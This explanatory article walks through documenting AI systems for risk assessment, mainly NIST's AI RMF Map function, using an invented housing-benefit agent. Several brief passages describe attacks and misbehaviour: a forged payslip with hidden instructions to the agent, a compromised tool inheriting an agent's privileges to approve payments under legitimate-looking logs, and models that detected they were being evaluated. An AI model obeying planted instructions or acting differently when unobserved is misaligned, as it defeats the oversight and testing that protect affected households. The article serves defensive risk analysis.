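# Documenting context, capabilities and affected parties in AI risk management frameworks

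## What a risk assessment needs to know about an AI system

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could cause harm, judging how serious that harm would be, and deciding what to do about it. Governments and standards bodies have published frameworks with steps and questions that an organisation works through before it puts a system into use and again while the system runs. In the early steps, the organisation mostly records what the system is for, what it can do, which other software and data it can reach, how it has behaved so far and whom it affects. It assigns a level of risk only after recording this information.

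The knowledge needed for that description is usually split between organisations. A provider, the organisation that develops or supplies a system, knows how it built and tested the system but often knows little about where customers will use it. A deployer, the organisation that uses the system, knows the setting but may know little about the technology. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that deployers may not recognise when their use carries risks that the developer did not see.

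AI agents make the description harder to keep accurate. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human direction at each step. A tool is an outside function the agent can call, such as a database query or a payment, and a permission is the authority to read, change or trigger something through a tool. An office can add a tool or widen a permission in an afternoon without changing the underlying model or updating the documentation.

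### One model, different risks

When a language model drafts letters for a clerk, the clerk has a chance to catch an error. If the same model is connected to a payment system, the same error can stop a family's rent money before anyone has read it. Studying the model alone can't reveal this difference in risk, because the model is the same in both cases.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a tuple, A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the agent runs and P its authority and privileges. Security risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and the excess carries through into tool calls. This can happen even when there is no attacker and the agent is working as intended. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security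 agencies in five countries, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine" the level of risk it can introduce.

That is a fair account of how much damage an agent could do, but it leaves out the setting, which can make the same error more serious even when the system's permissions are unchanged. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) points out that a hallucination, meaning a fluent but false output, might be tolerable in marketing copy and unacceptable in legal work. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting under the US National Science Foundation, notes that a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than the same robot spilling water in the home of a person who needs assistance.

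Facts about the model still belong in the assessment. *AI Safety* (2026) separates failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from failures in the software, permissions and oversight around it. A fault of the first kind carries over into every system built on that model. But Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, conclude that nobody can assess safety properties independently of the surrounding system and its operational context. The assessment therefore also needs system-level documentation, which covers the model, tools, data, interfaces and safeguards as a whole.

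### An invented example: the housing-benefit agent

In an invented town, the housing-benefit office serves 12,000 households. It runs an agent that reads applications, checks incomes, writes to claimants and can suspend payments. The agent also stores past cases and draws on them when a new one looks similar.

| Tool | Permission | Who bears a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Application reader | Read every application and its attachments | The applicant and everyone named on the form |
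| Income register | Look up any resident; change nothing | Residents with similar names, including some who never applied |
| Letter service | Send letters in the office's name without staff approval | Whoever opens the letter |
| Payment control | Suspend a payment at once; only a caseworker can restart it | The household and its landlord |
| Case memory | Read and add notes on past cases | Later applicants whose cases look alike |

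The payment permission is lopsided. A wrong suspension takes effect in seconds, while the correction waits for a caseworker.

The system affects more people than the claimants. An affected party is any person, group or organisation that a system's outputs or actions affect, whether or not they use it. A claimant's partner and children depend on the payment. The agent looks up the earnings of an adult son who lives at home and may never know. Landlords wait for the rent, and caseworkers deal with the complaints. NIST notes in *Framing Risk* that the communities a system may harm "are not always direct users". In this office most of them are not, and nearly all of them would be missing from a log of who typed what into the system.

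### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

The International Organization for Standardization's general standard, *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". NIST defines it as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and counts harm to individuals, communities and society. The ISO definition is broader, but what it covers depends heavily on whose objectives the assessor has in mind. If the benefit office's only stated objective is to cut overpayments, a family whose benefits are wrongly suspended hardly counts as a deviation from it.

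The most workable definition for reading the frameworks is older than both. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

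Kaplan and Garrick object to the common shorthand "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Suppose the benefit office's agent wrongly suspends payments to 12 households a year, and there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a fault suspends payments to all 12,000 at once. Probability times consequence is 12 households a year in both scenarios. An appeals desk can handle the 12 wrongful suspensions, but the fault would leave the whole caseload without rent money in the same week. Any framework that reduces its answers to one score has this problem.

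A system's documentation supplies the information for the triplets. In one scenario, the income register returns the record of a different person with the same name, so the agent infers undeclared earnings and suspends the payment.

Tools and permissions determine whether this harm is possible. If the agent could not control payments, the error would lead only to a mistaken letter. The assessor needs to know the system's capabilities, meaning what it can do whether or not anyone intended it, because a list of scenarios based on intended uses will miss the unintended ones. The agent's action history helps the assessor estimate likelihood, since it shows how often lookups have returned the wrong person and how many suspensions caseworkers later reversed. Knowing the affected parties helps the assessor estimate consequence, since a suspension here affects two children and a landlord as well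 as the claimant. Context, meaning the purpose, setting, users, laws and organisational conditions in which the system operates, is relevant to all of these judgements. The assessor needs it to know that the money pays rent, how much notice the law requires before a suspension, and in which months the office is too busy to check anything.

The division is not perfectly clean. Permissions also affect consequence, for instance if the agent can suspend accounts in bulk.

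The assessment then considers controls, the measures meant to reduce each risk. If a caseworker must confirm each suspension, the scenario becomes less likely. The risk that remains after such measures is the residual risk. An organisation typically records the results in a risk register, which lists each risk with its likelihood, impact, controls and owner. Kaplan and Garrick loosely describe risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so more safeguards reduce the risk but never bring it to zero. ISO also cautions that a control may not have the effect its designers assumed. For example, a caseworker who has to confirm 200 suspensions in a morning is a weaker control than the register indicates.

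No list of scenarios is complete. Critics of a well-known American study of reactor safety said they worried less about the scenarios on the list than about the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point and add a category called "other", to which the analyst must assign a probability on whatever evidence exists. For agents this category can be very large. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes assessors who must approve systems whose possible activities nobody can enumerate, and who therefore often refuse. The usual solution is to restrict what the agent can do until it fits a conventional assessment. Narrow permissions shrink Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. If the benefit agent has no tool for changing bank details, for example, many scenarios that nobody has imagined become impossible.

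### Declared, tested and observed evidence

Kaplan and Garrick also hold that risk is relative to the observer. In their example, a man who does not know there is a rattlesnake in his mailbox sees no risk in reaching for his letters, while people who know about the snake see a great deal. A risk judgement is therefore only as good as the evidence behind it, and evidence about AI systems comes in three kinds.

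Declared evidence is what an organisation states about a system: its purpose, its permitted uses and the tools it has. Suppose the benefit office declares that the agent suspends a payment only after two separate income mismatches. This establishes what the office intends and gives an auditor something to check, but it is not proof that the agent works that way, since the office may be honestly mistaken. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). No central authority verifies that the names and descriptions of MCP tools fully describe their effects, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The model chooses tools from those descriptions and does not see the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) describes how the two can differ. In one example,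 a tool described as searching for local files by name deletes the file instead, so an office that copied the description into its records would be documenting something false.

Tested evidence comes from trials of the system. For example, the office might run 500 made-up applications through the agent against a copy of the payment system. Tests can cover scenarios that are too rare or too harmful to wait for, such as a forged payslip with hidden instructions to the agent. However, the results may not hold in the real office. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) states that test evidence supports a claim about the system in use only to the extent that the test conditions correspond to operational reality. Tests on clean, typed forms reveal little about how the agent handles photographs of handwritten ones. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed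 AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, adds that AI outputs can vary under identical inputs, and that some models have detected when an evaluation was under way. The second finding is more troubling because it raises the suspicion that such models behave differently once the test is over, and more test cases of the same kind would not remove that suspicion.

Observed evidence comes from records of actual operation, especially the action log, a time-ordered record of an agent's steps, tool calls and results. It avoids the mismatch between laboratory and office, but it is incomplete. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' use for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). About 8,000 of them, or 0.8 per cent, appeared irreversible. Claude itself classified the calls, and the researchers could not determine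 whether the financial trades it ordered were ever executed. The benefit office has the same difficulty on a small scale, because its log shows a suspension command but not a rent payment missed as a result.

Logs can also be misleading. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under the trusted agent's identity, so the attack takes longer to discover.

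A risk assessment also needs to account for failures that have not happened yet. If caseworkers check 300 suspensions and find none wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and even that assumes independent cases and unchanged conditions. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, requires this uncertainty to be carried into the decision as an upper bound or an explicit abstention, "never a silent zero". It also keeps the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision as three separate records. In the benefit office these might be a pass on 500 cases, a note that the cases covered typed forms only, and a manager's approval on condition that a caseworker confirms each suspension. A single entry reading "tested and approved" would hide the lack of testing on handwritten forms.

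Observed evidence is also the least common kind in the literature on arguing that an AI system is safe. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies gathered up to August 2025 and found that at most 10 per cent linked their safety claims to operational monitoring and governance actions.

New tool access, retraining or a supplier's update to the model can invalidate this evidence, as Lee and colleagues note. A template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore has the organisation repeat its assessment on every change of authority and answer each row "with evidence, not assertion". Repeating everything would be expensive, and *agent-risk* (2026) examines when existing logs are enough to approve a change and when new runs are needed. If the benefit office let its agent restart payments as well as suspend them, a year of logs would still describe the old agent accurately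 but would contain no restarts.

### Origins of the practice

The practice of describing a system before judging it comes from general risk management, where it is called "establishing the context". Engineers Australia, a professional body, quotes the definition from ISO's 2009 vocabulary: defining the external and internal parameters to take into account, and setting the scope and risk criteria. In the 2018 edition of ISO 31000, the clause on scope, context and criteria comes directly before the one on risk assessment. This order matters because an office that decides in advance how many wrongful suspensions it will accept cannot quietly adjust the limit to fit the result. A third edition of ISO 31000 is at the committee-draft stage.

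Machine learning researchers developed their own forms of documentation between 2018 and 2021. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, first circulated in 2018 and was finalized in 2021. It proposed that every dataset come with an account of why and how its makers collected it and what uses suit it. In 2019, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed short documents that give a model's intended uses and its measured performance across different conditions and groups of people. The same year, Matthew Arnold and colleagues proposed *FactSheets*, modelled on the declarations of conformity that suppliers issue in other industries. Meta published its System Cards in 2021. NIST's *Map*, guidance on the part of its AI framework that deals with context, lists all four as references on documenting limitations. Datasheets and model cards suit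 a dataset or model that its makers finish and hand over, but they have no obvious place to record changes a deployer makes later, such as adding a payment permission after a year.

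## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: the Map function

NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023. The framework covers whole systems and the settings in which people use them, so a deployer can use it to document things that datasheets and model cards leave out. Its Core lists outcomes for organisations to reach, which *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability, and applies throughout. Map sets out the context of a particular system and identifies its risks. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers decisions about how to respond to the risks. An organisation may take the functions in any order, but NIST expects most to begin with Map once Govern is in place.

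Map has five categories and 18 subcategories:

| Category | What the organisation documents or puts in place |
|---|---|
| Map 1: context | 1.1 purposes, users, laws and settings; 1.2 the team's mix of skills and backgrounds; 1.3 the organisation's mission and goals for AI; 1.4 business value; 1.5 risk tolerance; 1.6 system requirements |
| Map 2: categorisation | 2.1 tasks and methods; 2.2 knowledge limits and human oversight of outputs; 2.3 scientific integrity and test design |
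| Map 3: capabilities, benefits and costs | 3.1 potential benefits; 3.2 potential costs of errors; 3.3 application scope; 3.4 operators' proficiency; 3.5 oversight processes |
| Map 4: components | 4.1 technical and legal risks of components, including third-party ones; 4.2 internal controls for them |
| Map 5: impacts | 5.1 likelihood and magnitude of each impact; 5.2 regular feedback from outside the team |

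Each subcategory describes a finished state, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented". In a companion guide, the Playbook, NIST suggests a long list of actions and questions covering every subcategory. Fergusson (2023) condensed the Map actions into five recommendations in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group. He highlighted the advice to choose a solution without AI where it is more trustworthy and to stop any system that exceeds the organisation's maximum risk tolerance, either of which can end a project.

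### Purpose, scope and risk tolerance

Under Map 1.1, an organisation writes down the system's purposes, its users and what they expect, the laws and norms that apply, and the settings in which it might run. The Playbook adds to this list whether the system will support or replace human decisions, and whether an alternative without AI would do the job better. In the housing-benefit office, an ordinary database query could give caseworkers a weekly list of income mismatches. The query would probably miss some cases that the agent catches, but it could not stop anyone's rent money. NIST also tells organisations to expect people to reuse, repurpose and misuse widely deployed tools.

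In Map 3.3, which covers application scope, NIST favours a narrow scope. The Playbook gives the example of an open-ended chatbot that talks to the public on the internet, whose risks are hard to map because its tasks and settings vary so much. The risks of a chatbot that gives templated answers along a fixed path are much easier to map. This advice needs care with agents, because an agent with a narrow task can have wide authority. The benefit agent, for example, handles only housing benefit but can look up any resident's income.

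Map 1.5 covers risk tolerance, the level and type of risk that an organisation will accept. The Playbook's most useful suggestion is to set a maximum level of risk above which the organisation will not deploy the system or will retire it early. NIST also suggests reviewing "off-label" uses (those outside the approved purpose) and considering a "no-go" decision if the risk is too difficult to map. Stakeholders' financial and reputational interests should not influence the decision. However, NIST proposes no figures, and an office under pressure to cut overpayments has a reason to set a high limit.

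### Limits, components and suppliers

Map 2.2 covers the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output. Under the Playbook, an organisation should also document conditions outside the intended use, any dependence on upstream data or other AI systems, and connections to external networks, financial markets and critical infrastructure. Map comes closest to covering unintended capabilities in Map 2.3, where NIST suggests that organisations check for capabilities they did not plan for and revisit earlier risk management steps if they find any.

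Much of a typical AI system comes from other companies. For Map 4.1, the Playbook recommends listing third-party material, including foundation models, open-source software and data, and reviewing contracts, audit reports and suppliers' release schedules. Map 4.2 adds the organisation's controls on these components. One action under Map 4.2 is to treat a third party that prevents or hampers risk mapping as a sign of increased risk, which is especially helpful to a deployer with little leverage. If the supplier of the benefit agent's model won't disclose how it tested the model, the office can't supply that information itself, but it can record the refusal in its risk register.

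### Impacts and outside feedback

Under Map 5.1, the organisation estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, beneficial or harmful. These correspond roughly to the p and x in Kaplan and Garrick's triplets. The scenario comes from earlier entries, especially Map 3.2, where the organisation follows the Playbook to work out who and what could be harmed, when, and how. NIST lets the organisation rate impacts with anything from a red-amber-green scale to simulations, as long as it applies the same scale to all its AI systems. A colour scale is quick but has the weakness of any single score, so the organisation should keep the underlying estimates beside the colour.

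The estimates can draw on expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Incident reports are a weak source for now. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists collecting evidence and sharing incident information among the areas that still need work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) If few organisations report their failures, a benefit office that finds no reports of wrongful suspensions elsewhere learns little about how often they happen.

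Feedback under Map 5.2 can fill some of the gap, since people outside the team may experience harms the team doesn't know about. The Playbook also recommends that a team independent of design and development assess the system's impacts. Both measures depend on reaching the right people. The adult son whose earnings the agent looks up will not give feedback on a system he has never heard of, so the office would have to tell him about the lookup or consult someone who can speak for residents like him.

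### A Map record for the benefit agent

The office's record might look like this. The questions paraphrase the Playbook and the entries are invented.

| Subcategory | Question | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Does the system support or replace human decisions? Is there an alternative without AI? | Replaces the caseworker's decision to suspend a payment. Alternative: a weekly list of income mismatches | Declared |
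| 1.5 | What is the maximum acceptable risk? Which uses are off-label? | Six wrongful suspensions a year; no single fault may stop more than 50 payments. Off-label: fraud investigations | Declared |
| 2.2 | What are the system's limits and outside connections? | Sometimes mixes up residents with the same name; no trials on handwritten forms. Connects to the income register and payment system | Tested, in part |
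| 3.3 | How narrow is the scope? | Housing-benefit claims in this town; no other benefits | Declared |
| 4.1 | Which components come from third parties? | The language model and the income data | Declared |
| 4.2 | Which controls apply to them? Can outsiders audit the system? | Supplier gives 30 days' notice of model updates; office logs tool calls; no outside audit so far | Declared |
| 5.1 | How likely and how serious is each impact? | Wrongful suspension: 12 a year (amber). Suspension of all 12,000 households: 1 in 1,000 each year (red) | Estimated from trials |
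| 5.2 | Who outside the team gives feedback? | Claimants and landlords by telephone; a tenants' group every quarter | Declared |

Most of these entries rely only on the office's own statements. That is normal before deployment, but NIST does not require an organisation to label the evidence behind each entry. Without the last column, a reader could not tell whether an entry reports a trial result or something the office only hopes will happen.

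### From the record to a decision

Once Map is complete, the organisation should know enough to make an initial go/no-go decision on designing, developing or deploying the system. The benefit agent is a no-go because the office expects 12 wrongful suspensions a year but will accept only six, and the worst fault could stop 12,000 payments when the limit is 50. The office could require a caseworker to confirm each suspension, cap the number of suspensions the agent can order in a day, and then estimate the risks again. The decision is easy because the office set numerical limits under Map 1.5. If it had written "low tolerance for wrongful suspensions", which NIST's wording also permits, the same estimates could have supported either decision.

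If the project goes ahead, the record determines much of what the organisation tests. Under Measure 1.1, the organisation chooses metrics for the risks it listed in Map, starting with the most significant, and documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. Measure 2.4 to 2.12 cover particular properties, and all of these subcategories except Measure 2.5, on validity and reliability, contain the phrase "as identified in the map function". Measure 2.4 covers monitoring the behaviour of the system and its components in production. Measure 2.6 requires evidence that the system is safe and that its residual risk stays within the tolerance. The other six deal with security, transparency and accountability, explanation, privacy, fairness and environmental impact.

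Because of this dependence, an omission in Map can lead to a gap in the tests. If the office lists only claimants as affected parties, its privacy evaluation under Measure 2.10 may never cover the adult son.

The office can also use a numerical tolerance to work out how much testing it needs. If the agent orders 1,200 suspensions a year, a limit of six wrongful ones is an error rate of 0.5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher, the office would need about 600 independently checked suspensions with no errors. Its trial of 500 applications would be too small even if every one had ended in a correct suspension. NIST leaves this kind of test design to the organisation, though it is developing more guidance. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, describes a draft four-stage method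 for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives.

Under Manage, an organization makes the final decision on whether to proceed, ranks risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, and chooses whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one. Manage 1.4 requires it to document the residual risks to "downstream acquirers" of a system and to its end users. The benefit agent's end users are caseworkers, so on a literal reading, the office could satisfy Manage 1.4 without mentioning the households that might lose their rent money, even though Map 5.1 had covered them.

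### Where permissions, memory and action history fit

NIST defines an AI system as one that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This includes an agent that suspends payments, but the subcategories have no obvious place for an organisation to record what an agent may do.

Permissions are the most serious omission. If the office followed the Playbook's advice on outside connections under Map 2.2, it would record that its agent connects to the payment system, but not necessarily that the agent can suspend a payment and can't restart one. The inventory under Map 4.1 covers third-party material, so it could miss the payment control if the office built that itself. Map 4 as a whole extends to "all components", so an organisation can list every tool there and, on its own initiative, add a column for what each one can read,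 change or trigger.

Memory is also an awkward fit. The Playbook's questions about data are mainly about how an organisation collected and selected it, and the advice on scope mentions the time between retrainings. This guidance suits a system that changes when someone retrains it, but the benefit agent's case memory changes every time the agent adds a note. The office could describe the memory as an upstream data dependency under Map 2.2, but it would need to add that the agent both reads and writes this data.

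The action history in Map 5.1 comes from "past uses of AI systems in similar contexts", which suits a first deployment. A system's own record belongs mostly to Measure 2.4. The same division appears in NIST's crosswalk, which matches its framework row by row to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. The crosswalk matches the ISO item on recording event logs to Measure 2.4, 2.6 and 3.2 but to none of the 18 Map subcategories. It matches the item on "tooling resources" to Map 2.1, which concerns the methods a system uses for its tasks, not its authority to act.

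Keeping logs under Measure is sensible for a new system, which has none yet, but it causes a problem when an agent changes. NIST tells organisations to keep applying Map as context, capabilities and risks evolve, so a new permission should prompt a new Map record, and the existing log would be the best evidence for that record. An organisation that treats Map as a form it completed before launch will not think to use the log this way. The Playbook partly addresses this, since one of its questions for Map 4.2 is whether the organisation has mechanisms to log the system's processes and outcomes.

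In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, to help organisations identify risks particular to generative AI and choose how to address them. It lists 12 risks, including confabulation (NIST's term for hallucination) and the opaque integration of components from several suppliers, and links its suggested actions to the framework's subcategories. For the benefit office, the profile is a good source of scenarios about false statements in letters to claimants. It is less useful for the payment control, where the harm comes from an action even though the text may be flawless.

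### Flexibility and its costs

The framework is voluntary, sets outcomes without thresholds for meeting them, and lets organisations choose among the categories and subcategories. NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". An organisation could skip Map 5.2, set a lax tolerance under Map 1.5 and still describe its work as based on the framework. Two organisations' Map records may also be impossible to compare, which makes the records less useful to a regulator or a customer.

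The executive summary of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) presents the flexibility as deliberate, so that organisations of all sizes and in all sectors can use the framework, whatever their capacity. This is a good argument for flexible thresholds, since a pass mark that suited a hospital would make little sense for a company that uses AI to sort photographs. It is a weaker argument for letting organisations choose which subcategories to complete. A small office faced with 18 compulsory entries might fill them all with boilerplate, but it could still name the people its system affects.

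There is little evidence on how organisations use Map. NIST collects examples of organisations that build on the framework, but these can't show how many others leave Map unfinished, or whether a completed record prevents harm. Fergusson interprets the guidance but does not study its users. The US government's experience with its own agencies gives some indication of what organisations do when they can decide for themselves how much assessment a system needs.

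### Compulsory assessments in US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying any "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to housing and critical government services. Agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document that they follow this and the other minimum practices, and they must safely stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

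The assessment must cover the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data and the model's capability, its potential effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Much of this overlaps with Map. Unlike Map, the memorandum also requires a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development to examine the assessment, and a named individual to sign to accept the risk.

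It also has a rule that is useful for agents, although its list of contents has no entry for tools or permissions. Agencies must set out how they will reassess a system after a "significant modification", which Vought defines as a change that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. Giving an agent new permission to make payments would surely qualify, but a large addition to its memory might not, unless someone noticed that the agent's behaviour had changed.

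The memorandum still appears to be in force. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, applied it as current policy in August 2026. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM concluded that AI used to evaluate applicants is not high-impact in most instances. It reasoned that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can strongly influence the outcome without being subject to the safeguards. Many agencies had already applied similar reasoning in their inventories of AI uses, classifying tools that do not directly make the decision as not high-impact.

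If a federal agency ran the benefit agent and let it suspend payments on its own, the agent would almost certainly count as high-impact. If a caseworker had to confirm each suspension, OPM's reasoning might take the agent out of that category, and the agency would no longer have to write an impact assessment. Requiring confirmation reduces the risk, but it would then also remove the agency's duty to check whether the confirmation works. Vought's text offers some protection against this because it allows a high-impact determination with or without human oversight. OPM's insistence on independent review also helps, since an overloaded caseworker could hardly provide it.

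Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after a written risk assessment of the specific system, but must recertify the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and generally publish a summary. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a Department of Homeland Security directive, in effect since September, gives the department's own officer broader power to waive any of its AI rules, including its prohibitions. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, criticised the lack of independent review, public notice or an expiry date. Waivers must remain consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to high-impact uses. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects that a capable officer could justify a waiver anyway.

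Bowman also raised a problem with the directive's instruction to share AI models across the government. One part of the department may review a model for one mission, and another may then adopt it for a mission where it affects privacy and civil rights differently. The entries under NIST's Map 1.1 and Map 5.1 would then be out of date even though nobody had changed the model.

### The revision of version 1.0

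NIST stated on its website in August 2026 that it was revising the framework and that the Playbook would follow, but no replacement appears to have come out by early December. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, still uses the name "AI Risk Management Framework". The page's title reflects a presidential order issued the day before. Dickey's *AI by any other name* describes the order as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" across federal agencies while leaving legal definitions unchanged for now.

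The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. The part of Map most likely to be affected is Map 1.2, which expects the people who establish the context to reflect demographic diversity as well as broad expertise. It also calls for experience of the domain and of users, and an organisation could keep that part whatever the new wording. For a housing benefit system, for example, a team that includes someone who has lived on the benefit is more likely to list landlords among the affected parties.

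## Public documentation: NIST's draft templates and what agent developers disclose

To complete Map 4.1, a deployer needs facts about models that other companies built, and often has only what those companies choose to publish. Researchers and companies have proposed many formats for this documentation, including model cards, but the formats differ, which makes models hard to compare. In July 2026 NIST released a draft standard, NIST AI 300-1, that could give them a common structure. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for describing AI datasets and models to the public, and advice on writing and maintaining the documents.

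The draft comes from NIST's AI Standards Zero Drafts project, a pilot that began in March 2025. A zero draft is a detailed proposal that NIST writes with public input before a standards body starts its own work. NIST hopes to speed up standards writing and involve people who rarely sit on standards committees. It plans to submit the final version to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. The committee may change the text or decline to take it up. Any resulting standard would be voluntary, so its requirements would apply only to providers that claim to conform to it.

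### What a provider has to publish

The dataset template has seven top-level fields and the model template has eight. Each field is required, recommended or optional. A document must include the required fields to conform, and a provider should normally fill in the recommended fields but may leave them blank. NIST also offers a more detailed "default profile" for each template, which divides the fields into subfields and makes some of them stricter.

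| Model field | What the provider describes | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Name, version, developer | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Tasks, domains, limitations | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Licence, payments, owners | Optional | Required if outsiders can access the model under specific terms; otherwise recommended |
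| Design | Architecture, expected inputs and outputs | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Training methods and data | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Test methods, results, risk analyses | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, incidents, retirement | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Policies and review practices | Recommended | Recommended |

The minimum requirements are very low. A page that only identifies the model conforms to the base template. The default profile adds a short description and a version number for the document, plus a few items that depend on circumstances, such as the licence. A provider could therefore claim conformity to either without publishing any test results.

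The templates do more to standardize documentation than to increase disclosure. A provider that publishes information matching a field must put it in that field and keep unrelated material out. A buyer comparing five models would at least know where to look for the test results, and would notice when a provider had published none.

Anyone can write a further profile for a particular industry, technology or level of risk. A profile can add fields and make existing ones stricter, but it can't relax the base template. Amironesei and Dunietz expect that a profile for medical datasets would require a privacy policy, while one for astronomical images would probably leave it optional. A group of town councils could write a profile for models that handle benefit claims, and then buy only from suppliers that conform to it. If no buyer or regulator insists on a strict profile, suppliers can choose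 the base template.

### Intended use, capabilities and limits

Under the default profile, a provider should list any intended tasks it has defined for the model. That works for a model that reads X-rays, but the maker of a general-purpose language model could answer "text generation", which would be accurate but almost useless to a benefit office. The subfields for domains, anticipated uses, deploying organisations and out-of-scope uses are all optional.

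The same is true of the subfield for "intended stakeholders", the people and organisations that can benefit from the model or be affected by it. The label is unfortunate because it directs attention to the people the provider had in mind, which can leave out affected parties such as the adult son in the housing-benefit example.

Neither the base template nor the default profile has a field for capabilities. A reader has to infer them from the intended uses, the design and the test results. This is a problem for risk assessment, which has to include unintended capabilities. If a supplier discovers that its model can write convincing forged payslips, the best place to record this is probably the subfield for risk analyses, but a supplier that thinks of the template as a product description might leave it out.

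The provider should describe a model's limits in two places. Under intended use, it should describe technical constraints and known failures if it knows that people are likely to use the model for something it does badly. Under evaluation, it should report limits its tests revealed that users might not expect. Both recommendations depend on what the provider already knows, so a provider that does very little testing will have few limits to report.

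### Evaluation and risk analysis

The evaluation field is the most detailed of the risk-related fields. A provider should explain its test methods, identify the datasets it used and give results for the intended uses. It should also state which tests were automatic and which involved people. If it reports separately on several tasks, it must state which results belong to which task.

However, much of what a reader needs to interpret the results is optional, including uncertainty estimates and the number of cases in a test dataset. Suppose a supplier reports that its model reads the correct income from 98 per cent of application forms. If the supplier tested 50 forms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89 per cent to almost 100 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 5,000 forms, the range would be about 97.6 to 98.4 per cent. An office that handles thousands of applications could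 tolerate an error rate of 2 per cent but not 11 per cent, yet the supplier could leave out the number of forms and still conform.

Outside evaluation is also optional. A provider that reports it may include who ran the tests, what they covered and how much access the testers had. Access matters because a tester who can only send questions to a model may miss problems that someone who can examine its internal workings would find.

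NIST's draft model template recommends that a provider publish an analysis of risks and impacts if someone has publicly documented harm and traced it to the model or a similar one. The default dataset profile requires the equivalent field under the same condition. It is hard to see why the standard should be weaker for models. The condition also suits new kinds of system poorly, because the recommendation applies only after someone has publicly documented harm.

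### Trade-offs

Amironesei and Dunietz want documents to be informative but also "judicious", meaning that they leave out irrelevant, private or proprietary material. These aims conflict when the same fact helps both a careful buyer and an attacker. For example, if a model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a scanned payslip, the benefit office would want to know how often, but that information would also help anyone planning to cheat the office.

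A thorough document is also harder to read and to keep up to date. NIST suggests separate versions for different audiences, which helps readers but gives the provider more documents to maintain. NIST also recommends writing throughout development, when people still remember why they made each decision. It acknowledges that this takes more staff time than writing everything at the end.

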